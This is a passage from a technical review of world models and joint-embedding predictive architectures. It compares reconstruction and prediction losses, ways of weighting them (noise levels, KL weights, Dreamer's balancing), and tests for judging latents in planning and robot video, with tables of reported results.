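Gögl and Yau tested the five losses on synthetic data. They drew a 16-dimensional context latent from one of two clusters, made the target latent a noisy function of the context latent and an auxiliary factor, and used random neural networks to turn each latent into 32 observed numbers. They then used a linear probe to tell the clusters apart, where chance accuracy is 0.5. The probe's accuracy on the context latent was about 0.996 in most of the ten variants. The table shows five of these variants, with results averaged over five runs. The last column shows how far the context latents as a whole are from a standard Gaussian.

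| Loss | Context probe | Target probe | KL from Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELBO with SIGReg | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.11 |
| No KL terms | 0.995 | 0.984 | 10.5 |
| No KL terms, with SIGReg | 0.996 | 0.983 | 2.1 |
| No reconstruction terms | 0.571 | 0.543 | 0.02 |
| No reconstruction terms, with SIGReg | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.02 |

The latents that look most Gaussian contain the least information. The KL loss on s_x is a rate, so it penalises the information in the latent as well as any mismatch with the prior, while SIGReg penalises only the mismatch. Without a decoder to preserve the information, the KL loss removes most of it.

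So the decoders prevent collapse here, but the experiment gives little support to the rest of the objective, because reconstruction without any KL term did just as well on the context probe. The test was also easy for reconstruction, because the data contain no distractor and the centres of the two clusters lie eight standard deviations apart, which makes the cluster label the largest source of variation in the context latent.

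#### Results on tables of data

Gögl and Yau's full-scale version, Var-T-JEPA, learns from tables by hiding some columns and predicting their latents from the others. They compared it with T-JEPA, which has no decoders, and with the raw columns. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two classifiers, a small neural network and XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. The last two data sets are MNIST digits with added noise, treated as a table of pixels, and a fully synthetic one.

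| Classifier and input | Adult | Covertype | Electricity | Credit card | Bank marketing | MNIST | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, raw columns | 84.9 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| Neural network, T-JEPA | 84.9 | 40.8 | 62.7 | 77.4 | 61.6 | 11.3 | 69.2 |
| Neural network, Var-T-JEPA | 85.2 | 67.9 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 82.2 | 69.5 |
| XGBoost, raw columns | 86.4 | 80.7 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 90.0 | 88.1 | 94.9 |
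| XGBoost, T-JEPA | 85.4 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 80.1 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.1 |
| XGBoost, Var-T-JEPA | 85.5 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 | 87.2 | 94.5 |

Var-T-JEPA is much more reliable than T-JEPA, which seems to have collapsed on Covertype and MNIST. But classifiers usually do no better with Var-T-JEPA's latents than with the raw columns. XGBoost did better with the raw columns on five of the seven data sets, and on the synthetic set a transformer classifier's score fell from 96.2% to 71.6% when it used the latents. T-JEPA also beat Var-T-JEPA on the synthetic set with four of the six classifiers that Gögl and Yau tried.

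These results are better evidence about adding decoders to a JEPA than about the ELBO. An exact ELBO weights all five losses equally, but on Adult, a census data set, the loss that contains the prediction had a final weight of 0.00001, compared with 1 for the loss for reconstructing the target. The synthetic cluster experiment did use equal weights. Gögl and Yau leave images and video to future work, so these experiments don't show whether Var-JEPA would keep the cars and drop the leaves.

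Var-T-JEPA's posterior also has a variance, which serves as a measure of uncertainty. Discarding the half of the Adult test cases with the most uncertain latents raised the neural network's accuracy from 85.2% to 92.1%. On the noisy MNIST images, this uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the amount of added noise, while the best of four standard alternatives reached 0.48. But two of those alternatives, random dropout and an ensemble of networks, were better for choosing which answers to withhold on both data sets where Gögl and Yau compared them.

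### Probabilistic JEPAs without a decoder

*VJEPA* keeps the probabilities and drops the decoders. Its target encoder returns a distribution q(s_y | y), and its predictor returns another distribution, p(s_y | s_x). The loss is

E_q[−log p(s_y | s_x)] + β KL(q(s_y | y) ‖ N(0, I)).

The prediction term equals KL(q ‖ p) plus the entropy of q, so it contains the RSSM's KL term. The fixed Gaussian in the other term keeps the target distributions from becoming too narrow or drifting too far from zero.

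The paper proves that this loss has no collapsed optimum, but the proof assumes that the target encoder already gives different distributions for different inputs. Without that assumption, a collapsed encoder can reach the minimum loss. The prediction term is at least the entropy of q, and the KL term is computed separately for each input. An encoder can therefore return, for every input, the one distribution that minimizes the sum of that entropy and the KL term, and the predictor can match it exactly without using the context. So in practice VJEPA relies on a slowly changing target encoder to prevent collapse, as many ordinary JEPAs do.

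VJEPA gains a way to plan under uncertainty. The planner encodes the history, draws candidate action sequences, samples a latent trajectory for each, and executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total cost. The paper also shows that planning with the mean gives the same answer as planning with the whole distribution if the cost is quadratic in the latent and the action doesn't affect the forecast's covariance.

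Where uncertainty does matter, the algorithm as written is flawed because it draws only one trajectory per action sequence. Suppose staying behind a lorry always has a cost of 1, while overtaking has a cost of 0 half of the time and 10 otherwise, for an average of 5. If ten of the candidate plans overtake, the chance that at least one of them draws a cost of 0 is above 99.9%, and the planner will choose that plan. Averaging several trajectories per plan, which the paper describes elsewhere, would fix this but would require more computation.

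The evidence for prediction is stronger than the evidence for making it probabilistic. The first version of the paper tested its models only on the 20-channel system with a strong distractor. With no distractor, VJEPA recovered the signal better than the plain JEPA (an R² of 0.999 against 0.93), but at the highest distractor scale it did worse (0.87 against 0.93). The ICML 2026 version, *VJEPA*, adds image benchmarks and a simulated running task, and reports that JEPA-type objectives withstood large distractors better than reconstruction-based world models. That result covers the whole JEPA family, including models that aren't probabilistic.

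*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* introduces a model called S-JEPA, which puts the randomness in the auxiliary latent. S-JEPA predicts the latents of hidden patches in a photograph. During training a posterior q(z | s_x, s_y) infers z from the visible and the hidden parts together, and a prior p(z | s_x) learns to guess z from the visible part alone. The loss is

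‖s_y − g(s_x, z)‖² + β KL(q(z | s_x, s_y) ‖ p(z | s_x)),

where g is the predictor. The KL term charges for every bit about the target that passes through z. Unlike Var-JEPA's auxiliary latent, this z can record which way the driver turned, because its posterior sees the outcome. With β at the right value, this is a negative ELBO up to scale, but the bound applies to the probability of the target's latent and not of its pixels.

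On ImageNet, a linear probe on the larger S-JEPA reached 78.3% accuracy, against 77.5% for a deterministic I-JEPA of the same size. With labels for only 1% of the images, S-JEPA reached 70.8% and I-JEPA 69.4%. I-JEPA was clearly better at telling species apart on the iNaturalist data set, with 48.4% against 44.3%. The main results come from single runs, so gaps of a point are weak evidence of a real difference.

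The uncertainty estimates, measured as variation across samples of z, had a rank correlation of 0.33 with prediction error over patches from many images, but only 0.16 within an image. They can therefore help identify hard predictions, but are a poor guide to where in an image the error lies.

S-JEPA's KL term does not prevent the encoder from collapsing. On 100 ImageNet classes, a probe reached 63.9% accuracy with a stop-gradient and a slowly moving target encoder, 41.7% with only the stop-gradient, and 1.2% with neither, where chance is 1%. This is the clearest evidence that making a JEPA probabilistic doesn't by itself prevent collapse the way the decoder did in Var-JEPA.

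In *Joint Embedding Variational Bayes*, Oji and Fieguth (2026) apply an ELBO to the latents of two distorted copies of an image. They report accuracy competitive with standard decoder-free methods, and strong results at detecting images unlike the training data. However, a density over latents can't detect anything unusual in a feature that the encoder has discarded.

### Whether to keep the decoder

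*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes three uses for a decoder in a world model: providing a training signal, inspecting the latents, and rendering imagined observations. Opponents of decoders have an alternative for each use.

A decoder is useful as a training signal because it penalizes the model for losing anything that takes up enough of the picture, which a penalty on the spread of the latents doesn't do. A JEPA with SIGReg can keep its latents well spread and still lose the ball in Pong, whereas Sobal and colleagues' reconstruction model usually kept the dot. This is a better argument for the decoder than the usual one, that it prevents collapse, because SIGReg and similar penalties also prevent collapse and an autoregressive decoder can itself let the latent collapse.

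A designer can inspect the latents by training a decoder after the encoder. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) does this with a small network on the frozen latents of JEPA world models. Training the decoder separately arguably gives a fairer view of what the latents contain, because it can't change the encoder. The images still need careful interpretation, since a powerful decoder may fill gaps with plausible detail. The S-JEPA researchers used a diffusion model as the decoder and held its random noise fixed, so that any difference between two images had to come from the latent. A decoder trained afterwards is less suitable when complete images are needed, for instance to test a robot controller, because it can only guess at objects that the latent has dropped.

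The remaining argument is that reconstruction retains detail for tasks nobody has thought of yet. The S-JEPA paper's tables provide a rough test of this, with linear-probe results for MAE, which uses reconstruction, and I-JEPA at the same network size.

| Task | MAE | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 90.5% | 86.7% |
| Judging distance | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 77.2% | 79.3% |
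| Telling species apart (iNaturalist) | 32.9% | 47.6% |

Reconstruction helped with counting, but it was far behind on identifying species, which also depends on fine detail. MAE may well encode that detail in a form that a linear probe can't extract. Training with a decoder rewards keeping information, but not making it easy to use.

For control, the usual reply is that an agent doesn't need to reconstruct pixels. *World Models* points to MuZero, which reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi with a model that predicts rewards, values and moves without reconstructing observations. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) matched Dreamer on the survival game Crafter, also without reconstruction. VJEPA proves that an optimal policy needs only the latent if the latent predicts the costs of every action sequence as well as the full history does. VJEPA's training doesn't guarantee this condition, as the paper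 acknowledges, and Pendharkar's patch is a case where a JEPA fails to meet it. MuZero learns from the rewards of the game it will play, so its success doesn't show that an agent can do without reconstruction when the task isn't known in advance.

There is direct evidence both for and against keeping a reconstruction loss. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that removing the loss made a world model less useful for improving a robot's policy on long manipulation tasks, whereas LeWorldModel had planned better without a decoder. The paper's explanation is that planning benefits from a compact latent, while learning a policy and estimating values need more detail about the scene. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, since the two results come from different models and tasks.

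A designer can also decode less than the whole frame, as Levy and colleagues did with their blurred photograph. The gated predictive autoencoder decodes the whole frame but applies its prediction loss only to selected latents, so the other latents can hold detail that is hard to predict.

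## Setting the weight of reconstruction against prediction

An objective that combines reconstruction and prediction must put their errors on a common scale, because pixel errors and latent errors have different units. In a Bayesian model, the ELBO measures both in nats, and the noise model determines how pixel error converts to nats.

### The exchange rate in the noise model

For a Gaussian decoder with standard deviation σ and an image of D numbers, the reconstruction loss is

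−log p(x | z) = ‖x − g(z)‖² / (2σ²) + D ln σ + constant.

Each unit of squared error adds 1/(2σ²) nats to the loss, which is 0.5 at σ = 1 and 50 at σ = 0.1. The KL term is not scaled this way, so σ determines how much detail is worth storing.

Suppose a frame of Pong has 64 by 64 pixels, and the ball covers four of them with brightness 1 on a background of 0. A reconstruction without the ball has a squared error of about 4, which lowers the ELBO by 2 nats at σ = 1 and by 200 nats at σ = 0.1. Recording which of 4,096 positions the ball is in takes up to ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats, so storing the ball in the latent raises the ELBO at σ = 0.1 but lowers it at σ = 1. In a world model, the KL term measures only the information that the prior did not predict. If the prior narrows the ball's next position to nine pixels, storing it takes at most 2.2 nats, so better prediction reduces the KL needed to keep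 detail.

Many training programs set σ implicitly. Using half the summed squared error as the reconstruction loss sets σ = 1. For pixels between 0 and 1, that assumes noise with a standard deviation as large as the difference between black and white. Rescaling the pixels to run from 0 to 255 multiplies the squared error by 65,025, which increases the weight of reconstruction even if no coefficient in the loss changes. Averaging the error over 4,096 pixels while still summing the KL term reduces that weight, and is equivalent to making σ 64 times larger. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, found such averaging in common implementations.

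### Learning the noise level

A modeller can fit σ instead of fixing it. The D ln σ term penalises a large σ and the squared error penalises a small one, and the best σ² for a given decoder is the mean squared error per pixel. Substituting that value leaves a loss of (D/2) ln(mean squared error) plus the KL term and a constant. The weight of the squared error relative to the KL term then adjusts during training. With 4,096 pixels, a 1% reduction in the mean squared error lowers the reconstruction term by about 20 nats, whether the reconstructions are crude or sharp.

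Rybkin and colleagues compared this method with fixing σ = 1 in the decoder and choosing the weight β on the KL term by hand. They used SVHN, a dataset of small photographs of house numbers. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better in both columns.

| KL weight | Bound on negative log-likelihood | FID |
|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 4,056 | 219.3 |
| β = 1 | 1,381 | 70.4 |
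| β = 0.1 | −1,223 | 28.3 |
| β = 0.01 | −3,186 | 27.9 |
| β = 0.001 | 21 | 44.5 |
| Learned σ, equivalent to β = 0.006 | −3,333 | 22.3 |

The setting that looks most neutral, β = 1 with σ = 1, was far from the best. Learning σ found a good weight in one run, though a finer grid might have closed part of the remaining gap. Both columns also score the model as a generator of images, and the σ that suits generation need not give the most useful latents. (Anyone converting between the two should use σ² = β. The paper states σ² = β/2, but its own loss includes the factor of ½ and gives σ² = β.)

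Learning σ can also fail. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) shows that σ converges to zero in a VAE with unlimited capacity, so the weight on reconstruction grows without limit and the decoder memorises the training images. Rybkin and colleagues did not have this problem with a single σ shared by all pixels. When a network set σ for each pixel on the CelebA face photographs, however, the likelihood bound improved from −6,374 to −7,814 but the FID worsened from 61 to 159. They suspect that the model concentrated on the pixels it could predict well. Separate variances, which preserved the signal in the two-channel example, are therefore risky for photographs.

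### What a weight other than one changes

When the Gaussian noise level σ is fixed, changing the weight β is equivalent to choosing a different σ, as Lucas and colleagues noted. This equivalence no longer holds once σ is learned, so *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) treats β and σ as separate parameters. The optimal σ corresponds to β = 1, and any other β has to be chosen separately because the likelihood doesn't determine it.

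The fork-in-the-road example has no noise level that could absorb a weight, so it shows the effect of β directly. The distribution over z that maximises the weighted objective is proportional to p(z) p(x | z)^(1/β). The last column is the resulting probability that the driver passes the petrol station.

| β | Probability of "left" | Weighted objective (bits) | Petrol station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.955 | −1.961 | 0.868 |
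| 1 | 0.875 | −2.059 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.802 | −2.128 | 0.761 |

The log evidence is −2.059 bits. With β = 0.5 the objective is above this value, so it is no longer a lower bound, and the inferred belief is overconfident. With β = 2 the objective is still a lower bound, but a looser one, and the belief stays too close to the prior. This is a reason to keep β at 1 when calibrated beliefs are needed, but it may not matter when the representation is only a compact input for another network.

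### The adjustments in Dreamer

Designers reweight anyway, because noise models are wrong and training can get stuck. DreamerV2, the second Dreamer agent, has an image decoder with σ = 1 and uses a KL weight of 0.1 for Atari games and 1 for continuous control (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*). For the image term, a KL weight of 0.1 is equivalent to a KL weight of 1 with σ ≈ 0.32.

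DreamerV2 also introduced *KL balancing*. Early in training the prior's forecasts are poor, and a KL term at full strength would damage the posterior by pulling it towards them. DreamerV2 therefore uses two copies of the term. One has a weight of 0.8 and a stop-gradient on the posterior, so it trains only the prior. The other has a weight of 0.2 and trains only the posterior.

Hafner and colleagues distinguish this from a β weight, and it does let the prior learn faster. But the encoder gets a gradient only from the copy of the KL term with weight 0.2. Apart from the effect of the recurrent state, which both distributions share, training therefore converges where it would with β = 0.2. On Atari, where the whole KL term is also scaled by 0.1, the encoder's effective weight is 0.02.

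*Free bits* protect against posterior collapse. *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016) sets a minimum amount of information for each group of latent dimensions, and the model gains nothing by encoding less than that. In DreamerV3, the next version of the agent, the loss contains max(1, KL) instead of the KL divergence. While the divergence is below 1 nat, this term has zero gradient, so only the reconstruction term trains the model. Since max(1, KL) is never smaller than the KL divergence and at most 1 nat larger, the loss with free bits alone still gives a valid bound on the evidence, at most 1 nat looser per time step. Free bits don't control what the free nat describes, which could be the ball or a leaf.

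Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, explain why DreamerV3 needed both free bits and unequal weights for training the prior and pulling the encoder towards it. Three-dimensional scenes contain much detail that is irrelevant to control, so earlier models needed a strong pull towards predictable latents. In games with static backgrounds a single pixel can matter, and the same pull would erase it. Free bits, with weights of 1 for the prior and 0.1 for the encoder, let them use the same settings on more than 150 tasks.

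This is the best evidence for a default weight, but it applies to a model that reconstructs. *MuDreamer* (2024) removed reconstruction and trained the latent to support predictions of quantities such as the agent's actions and the value of its situation. Without reconstruction, DreamerV3's default weights slowed learning on some tasks. Setting the encoder's weight to zero sped up learning at first but made it unstable later, while a weight of 0.05 worked. Some properties cannot be obtained by adjusting the KL weights. *VIGOR* (2026) notes that DreamerV3's KL terms do not train the model to encode two differently altered views of a scene alike, and adds a separate loss to do this.

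### Rewards against pixels

A world model for an agent usually predicts rewards too, and the likelihood can underweight them badly. With unit variances, a reward error of 1 adds 0.5 nats to the loss, as much as predicting black for a single white pixel. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that DreamerV2's reward loss was about a hundredth the size of its image loss. On simulated robot tasks, raising the reward weight from 1 to 10 or 100 greatly reduced the experience the agent needed. With a weight of 1, one agent failed to lift a lever because its model had learned a false link between the movements of the robot and the lever, and so predicted the wrong rewards. Agents trained without the image loss also did badly, and their results varied a lot between runs.

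Ma and colleagues argue that fitting a noise level for the reward would help only partly, because it would still treat each pixel as equal in importance to the entire reward. They replace each loss L with L/s + ln s, where s is a trainable number. The best s is the average of L, so every scaled loss L/s ends up near 1. A very small loss would then get a very large weight 1/s, so they use ln(1 + s) in place of ln s. This lowers the weight for an average loss of 0.01 from 100 to about 9.5. The method raised success rates or scores by 10 to 69 percentage points on visual robot tasks. It has no probabilistic justification, because it balances the losses by size and not by how much information they represent.

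### Trading reconstruction for prediction in robot video

Most video world models learn their latents in a separate stage. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct frames, the designer freezes it, and a second network learns to generate the next latent. Nothing in the first stage makes the latents easy to forecast. Scardecchia and Yang, in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, add a temporal loss to that stage:

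loss = (1 − λ) × reconstruction + λ × temporal

At λ = 0.5 the reconstruction and temporal losses have equal weight, and at λ = 0.7 the temporal loss counts about 2.3 times as much. On video, the reconstruction loss is the average absolute pixel error plus a measure of perceptual difference. The main temporal loss is the average absolute error in predicting the next latent from the current one and the action, with a stop-gradient on the target. Neither loss is in nats, so one can only find a good λ by experiment.

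#### A synthetic test

Each observation in the first test had 102 numbers. Two were a signal that changed by exactly the agent's action at each step, and the other 100 were fresh white noise. The temporal loss was contrastive, so the model had to pick out each latent's true successor from among many others.

With a 100-dimensional latent, training on reconstruction alone (λ = 0) gave latents that were as hard to forecast as the raw observations. Training on the temporal loss alone (λ = 1) cut the errors on the signal and on the next latent by about a factor of 100, but reconstruction was very poor. At λ = 0.5, reconstruction was nearly as good as at λ = 0, and the next-latent error was almost 50 times lower.

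A latent can hold nearly all the noise and still be so predictable probably because the error is measured relative to the latent's variance. If a latent stores the signal with an amplitude of 10 and a noise value with an amplitude of 1, about 99% of the variance can be predictable, yet a decoder can recover both. Training has then made the noise small without removing it. That may be enough for a network that has to generate the latents, but it doesn't free any capacity.

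#### The frontier on real video

For the main experiments, Scardecchia and Yang fine-tuned the autoencoder of FLUX.1, an image generator, on Bridge V2, a collection of robot-arm recordings, training each version for 80,000 updates. To measure predictability, they fitted a linear predictor to the frozen latents and computed the share of the next latent's variance that it couldn't explain. Raising λ from 0 to 0.7 lowered this share from 0.21 to 0.07 and raised the reconstruction error by 54%. The table gives the reconstruction error at each weight for an ordinary decoder and for one that also sees an earlier frame.

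| λ | Ordinary decoder | Decoder that sees a past frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0294 | 0.0231 |
| 0.1 | 0.0314 | 0.0237 |
| 0.3 | 0.0345 | 0.0257 |
| 0.5 | 0.0379 | 0.0288 |
| 0.7 | 0.0451 | 0.0375 |

The *past-conditioned decoder* eases the trade-off between reconstruction and prediction because consecutive frames share most of their content. If the decoder can copy the table and the wall from the previous frame, the latent needs to carry only what that frame lacks. At λ = 0.5 this decoder reconstructed as well as an ordinary one trained without temporal loss, and the linearly unpredictable share was about half as large.

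The copying leaves the latent less complete by itself as the temporal weight grows. When Scardecchia and Yang disabled the past frame or replaced it with one from another example, the error rose by a factor of about 1.7 at λ = 0 and at least 2.8 at λ = 0.7. An incomplete latent doesn't harm a simulator that always has a starting frame, but a planner that reads only the latent could miss information. The decoder also trains with the immediately preceding frame, but in a rollout it keeps using the first frame, which may be dozens of steps old.

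#### The cost of equal reconstruction

A separate experiment used the ordinary decoder and trained each autoencoder until it reached the same reconstruction error.

| Objective | Updates needed | Components holding 95% of latent variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction alone | 4,400 | 388 |
| With pixel prediction | 8,900 | 445 |
| With contrastive prediction | 96,000 | 293 |
| With latent prediction | 156,500 | 177 |

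Latent prediction needed about 35 times as many updates as reconstruction alone and took about 30 hours on one GPU instead of 1.3. It reduced the world model's pixel error by 3% under ordinary conditions, 14% on videos from other robot setups, and 22.5% when the model generated each frame in only two sampling steps.

Pixel prediction barely helped. It decodes the predicted latent and compares the resulting image with the next frame, so its loss doesn't measure whether the latents are simple to forecast. The predictor network can learn a complicated rule, and the loss still rewards the encoder for keeping fine detail for the decoder. This would explain why pixel prediction spread the latents over more components, while latent prediction concentrated them.

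Other evidence is more favourable to predicting pixels. *Video Generation with Predictive Latents* (2026) encodes only the early frames of a clip and trains the decoder to reconstruct them and predict the rest. Video generators trained on these latents converged 52% faster than with the autoencoder of Wan2.2, a large video model, and scored better on a standard measure of video quality. But the comparison is between two complete systems, so it is harder to credit the gains to the prediction loss alone. The method also differs from the one that uses the FLUX encoder. Hiding the later frames forces the latent of a whole clip to describe motion, whereas the FLUX encoder sees one frame at a time.

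#### Rollouts and judging robot policies

In the last comparison, every autoencoder received 80,000 updates, and the temporal losses used λ = 0.7. Pixel errors are multiplied by 1,000. The policy columns give the correlation, across 17 tasks, between three robot controllers' success rates in the world model and on real robots.

| Autoencoder training | Error on new robot setups | Error late in long rollouts | Policy correlation, 10 sampling steps | Policy correlation, 2 sampling steps |
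|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 34.8 | 46.8 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction, ordinary decoder | 36.2 | 47.9 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction, past frame | 31.5 | 44.6 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Inverse dynamics, past frame | 27.9 | 39.4 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Latent prediction, past frame | 27.5 | 39.1 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The past-conditioned decoder improved the pictures but not the policy evaluation, so the gains in evaluation come from the temporal losses. With ten sampling steps those gains are uncertain, because the difference between 0.62 and 0.51 has a standard error of 0.07 and the autoencoder without fine-tuning did as well as inverse dynamics. With two steps the gains are clear, since both temporal models ranked all three controllers correctly, while the models trained only on reconstruction ranked two of them in the wrong order.

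These correlations come from one training run per model. A vision-language model classified each attempt as a success or failure, and in a check on real recordings it misclassified 6 of 24 failures as successes.

### A procedure for choosing the weight

Rezende and Viola suggest that the designer set a limit on reconstruction error instead of a weight. Training then minimises the KL term subject to that limit. A multiplier on the reconstruction error, which acts as 1/β, rises while the error is above the limit and falls once it is below. People can usually judge an acceptable error more easily than an acceptable number of nats. A designer could also replace the KL term with a prediction loss, and the limit on reconstruction error would then rule out a constant latent.

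However, a low average error can hide the loss of small details that matter. Losing the ball in Pong adds less than 0.001 to the mean squared error per pixel, so a model could lose it and still meet a tolerance of 0.001. Rezende and Viola also allow limits on other measures, such as how well a classifier recognises the reconstructions. When the task's requirements are known, it is safer to limit the error on those directly, for example the error of a probe for the ball.

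These ideas combine into a practical order of work:

1. If the losses are likelihoods, sum them over all dimensions, learn one shared σ and start with β = 1. Otherwise start with a small temporal weight, such as λ = 0.1.
2. Fix the largest acceptable error for each quantity the task needs, before looking at any results.
3. Train at several weights, including zero, with the same number of updates. For each one, record the reconstruction error, the probe errors, and the prediction error divided by the latent's variance.
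4. Discard the weights that break a limit. Train the planner or generator on the remaining latents and compare them on the intended use.
5. Repeat the best two or three with new random seeds.

On Scardecchia and Yang's hardware, an autoencoder with the ordinary decoder took about 31 hours to train and a small world model took 17, so training both at five values of the weight would take about 240 GPU-hours. Shorter initial runs can eliminate the worst values, but some failures appear only late in training, as in MuDreamer.

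| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| σ keeps falling, but the error on new data doesn't | The decoder is memorising | Set a floor for σ or an error tolerance |
| The KL term stays at the free-bits threshold | The latent adds little to the forecast | Lower the encoder's KL weight and check σ |
| The prediction loss and the latent's variance fall together | The encoder is shrinking the latents | Fix their scale |
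| Prediction error falls while rollouts get worse | The temporal weight is too high | Lower it |
| Reconstructions fail with the wrong past frame | The decoder supplies what the latent lacks | Probe the latent by itself |

### Why the best weight moves

The fourth warning sign appeared when Scardecchia and Yang replaced the FLUX encoder with DINOv2, a network whose features describe the content of images. The table shows one run per weight, all using the past-conditioned decoder, with pixel errors multiplied by 1,000. FVD measures how far generated videos are from real ones. Lower is better for every metric.

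| λ | Next-latent error | Error on new robot setups | Error late in long rollouts | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 35.1 | 30.9 | 26.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.156 | 30.3 | 26.8 | 21.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.058 | 29.7 | 32.4 | 36.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.026 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 56.2 |

The next-latent error fell with each increase in λ, so tuning λ to minimise it would have led to 0.7, the worst setting for long rollouts and for FVD. With the FLUX encoder, however, long rollouts were better with a large λ, while FVD improved for weights from 0.1 to 0.5 and got worse at 0.7.

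The effect of latent prediction also depends on the size of the world model. With a larger model, latent prediction at λ = 0.7 still helped on new robot setups and with two sampling steps, but its advantage on long rollouts shrank and it made ordinary forecasts worse. A larger network may be able to learn complicated dynamics without help from the latents, but it cannot recover detail that the encoder has dropped.

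Designers still have to choose a balance when the weights are adjusted automatically. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) adds three loss terms to DreamerV3, which makes the starting weights harder to tune, and uses a version of HarmonyDream's method to adjust them during training. But such methods rely on the sizes of the losses, which don't show what the model is for. In the DINOv2 experiment, λ = 0.7 does better on pixel error in new robot setups and λ = 0.1 does better on long rollouts, so the designer has to choose between them.

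## Testing the choice in agents and robots

In the DINOv2 experiment, the weight with the lowest next-latent error gave the worst long rollouts. Tests for comparing latents often give conflicting results like this. The common ones are linear probes, forecast error, long rollouts, planning success and reward, and each can mislead in a different way.

### What each test can distort

A linear probe shows whether a latent holds a quantity, but not whether a planner can use it. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) tests four versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T, a block-pushing task. It reports probe scores of 0.89 or 0.90 for the task's state in all four, while planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The probe did detect a fifth, collapsed version, which succeeded 2% of the time.

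Because these planners rank plans by latent distance to the goal, the scale of each feature matters. Suppose a latent stores the agent's position multiplied by ten and the block's position unscaled. One plan puts the block exactly on target but leaves the agent 0.3 units from its goal position, for a squared latent distance of 3² = 9. Another puts the agent in place but leaves the block 2 units off target, for a squared distance of 4. The planner chooses the second plan and fails, although a probe would recover both positions perfectly. *FF-JEPA* (2026) found a similar pattern on Push-T. Across four world models, the order of planning success matched the block's weight in the latent distance but not the linear decodability of the block's pose, though four models are too few to establish the cause.

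Probe scores can predict planning performance when the latent has the right geometry. Klindt and colleagues found that control cost tracked linear recovery of the true latents across all their models. Under their Gaussian assumptions, a perfect linear fit must be a rotation, which preserves distances.

Forecast error has a different weakness, which is that a model with lower error can be worse at ranking actions. A planner has to rank alternative actions, including ones that nobody took in the training data. Suppose two plans would end 1.0 and 1.2 units from the goal. A model that forecasts 1.5 and 1.7 is off by 0.5 each time but picks the right plan, while one that forecasts 1.15 and 1.05 is off by only 0.15 each time but picks the wrong one. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tests for this by restoring a simulator to the same state, running several action sequences from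 it, and measuring how much worse the model's choice is than the best one available.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, where a dot must pass through a door to reach a target in another room. Among three checkpoints whose one-step errors varied sevenfold, the more accurate models planned better for nearby goals. For goals 100 steps away, the two most accurate models did worse than random actions. The checkpoints also differed in how much history they received, which could explain the reversal. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) instead attributes poor long-range planning to the planning objective. In the reproduction, planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away, and the paper argues that this gap could be closed without improving the model.

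Forecast error can also be low just because little in the scene moves. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) fed 32 random actions through a predictor and measured the ratio of the spread of the resulting latents to how far the latents moved. The ratio was 0.67 on Push-T but 0.0004 on a task called SLIM, where the model's predictions barely depended on the actions. This check needs no simulator, but a model can pass it and still plan badly.

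Long rollouts expose accumulating errors, but comparisons of decoded frames also depend on the decoder. Planning success measures the whole system, including search and replanning. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) executed the action sequences that two planners had considered and found the models' scores informative but unreliable. Planning still succeeded, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the scores were right. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) separates prediction errors from other causes of planning failure by replacing the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly. Across 16 simulated robot tasks, it concludes that a learned model can guide planning only when the target is close to the end of the imagined trajectory.

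Reward is closest to what an agent's designer wants, but it also depends on exploration, policy learning and how the benchmark counts success. Kim recommends matching the test to the claim, for example by using occlusion tasks to test memory and substituted actions to test counterfactual prediction.

### Dreamer without a decoder

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent must gather resources and survive. Its score is a geometric mean of success rates on 22 achievements, so raising one achievement from 0% to 1% of episodes increases the score more than raising another from 90% to 100%. *Dreamer-CDP* reports the following results after a million steps, with standard deviations.

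| Agent | What replaces or provides reconstruction | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Reconstructs the frame | 14.5 ± 1.6% | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| Dreamer-CDP | Predicts the frame's embedding | 16.2 ± 2.1% | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| MuDreamer | Predicts actions and values | 7.3 ± 2.6% | 5.6 ± 1.6 |
| DreamerPro | Matches clusters of altered views | 4.7 ± 0.5% | not reported |

Dreamer-CDP keeps DreamerV3's recurrent state and KL terms but removes the reconstruction loss. Instead, it uses the recurrent state to predict a deterministic embedding of the next frame, with a stop-gradient on the target. The sequence model and predictor learn much faster than the encoder so that the predictor stays near-optimal.

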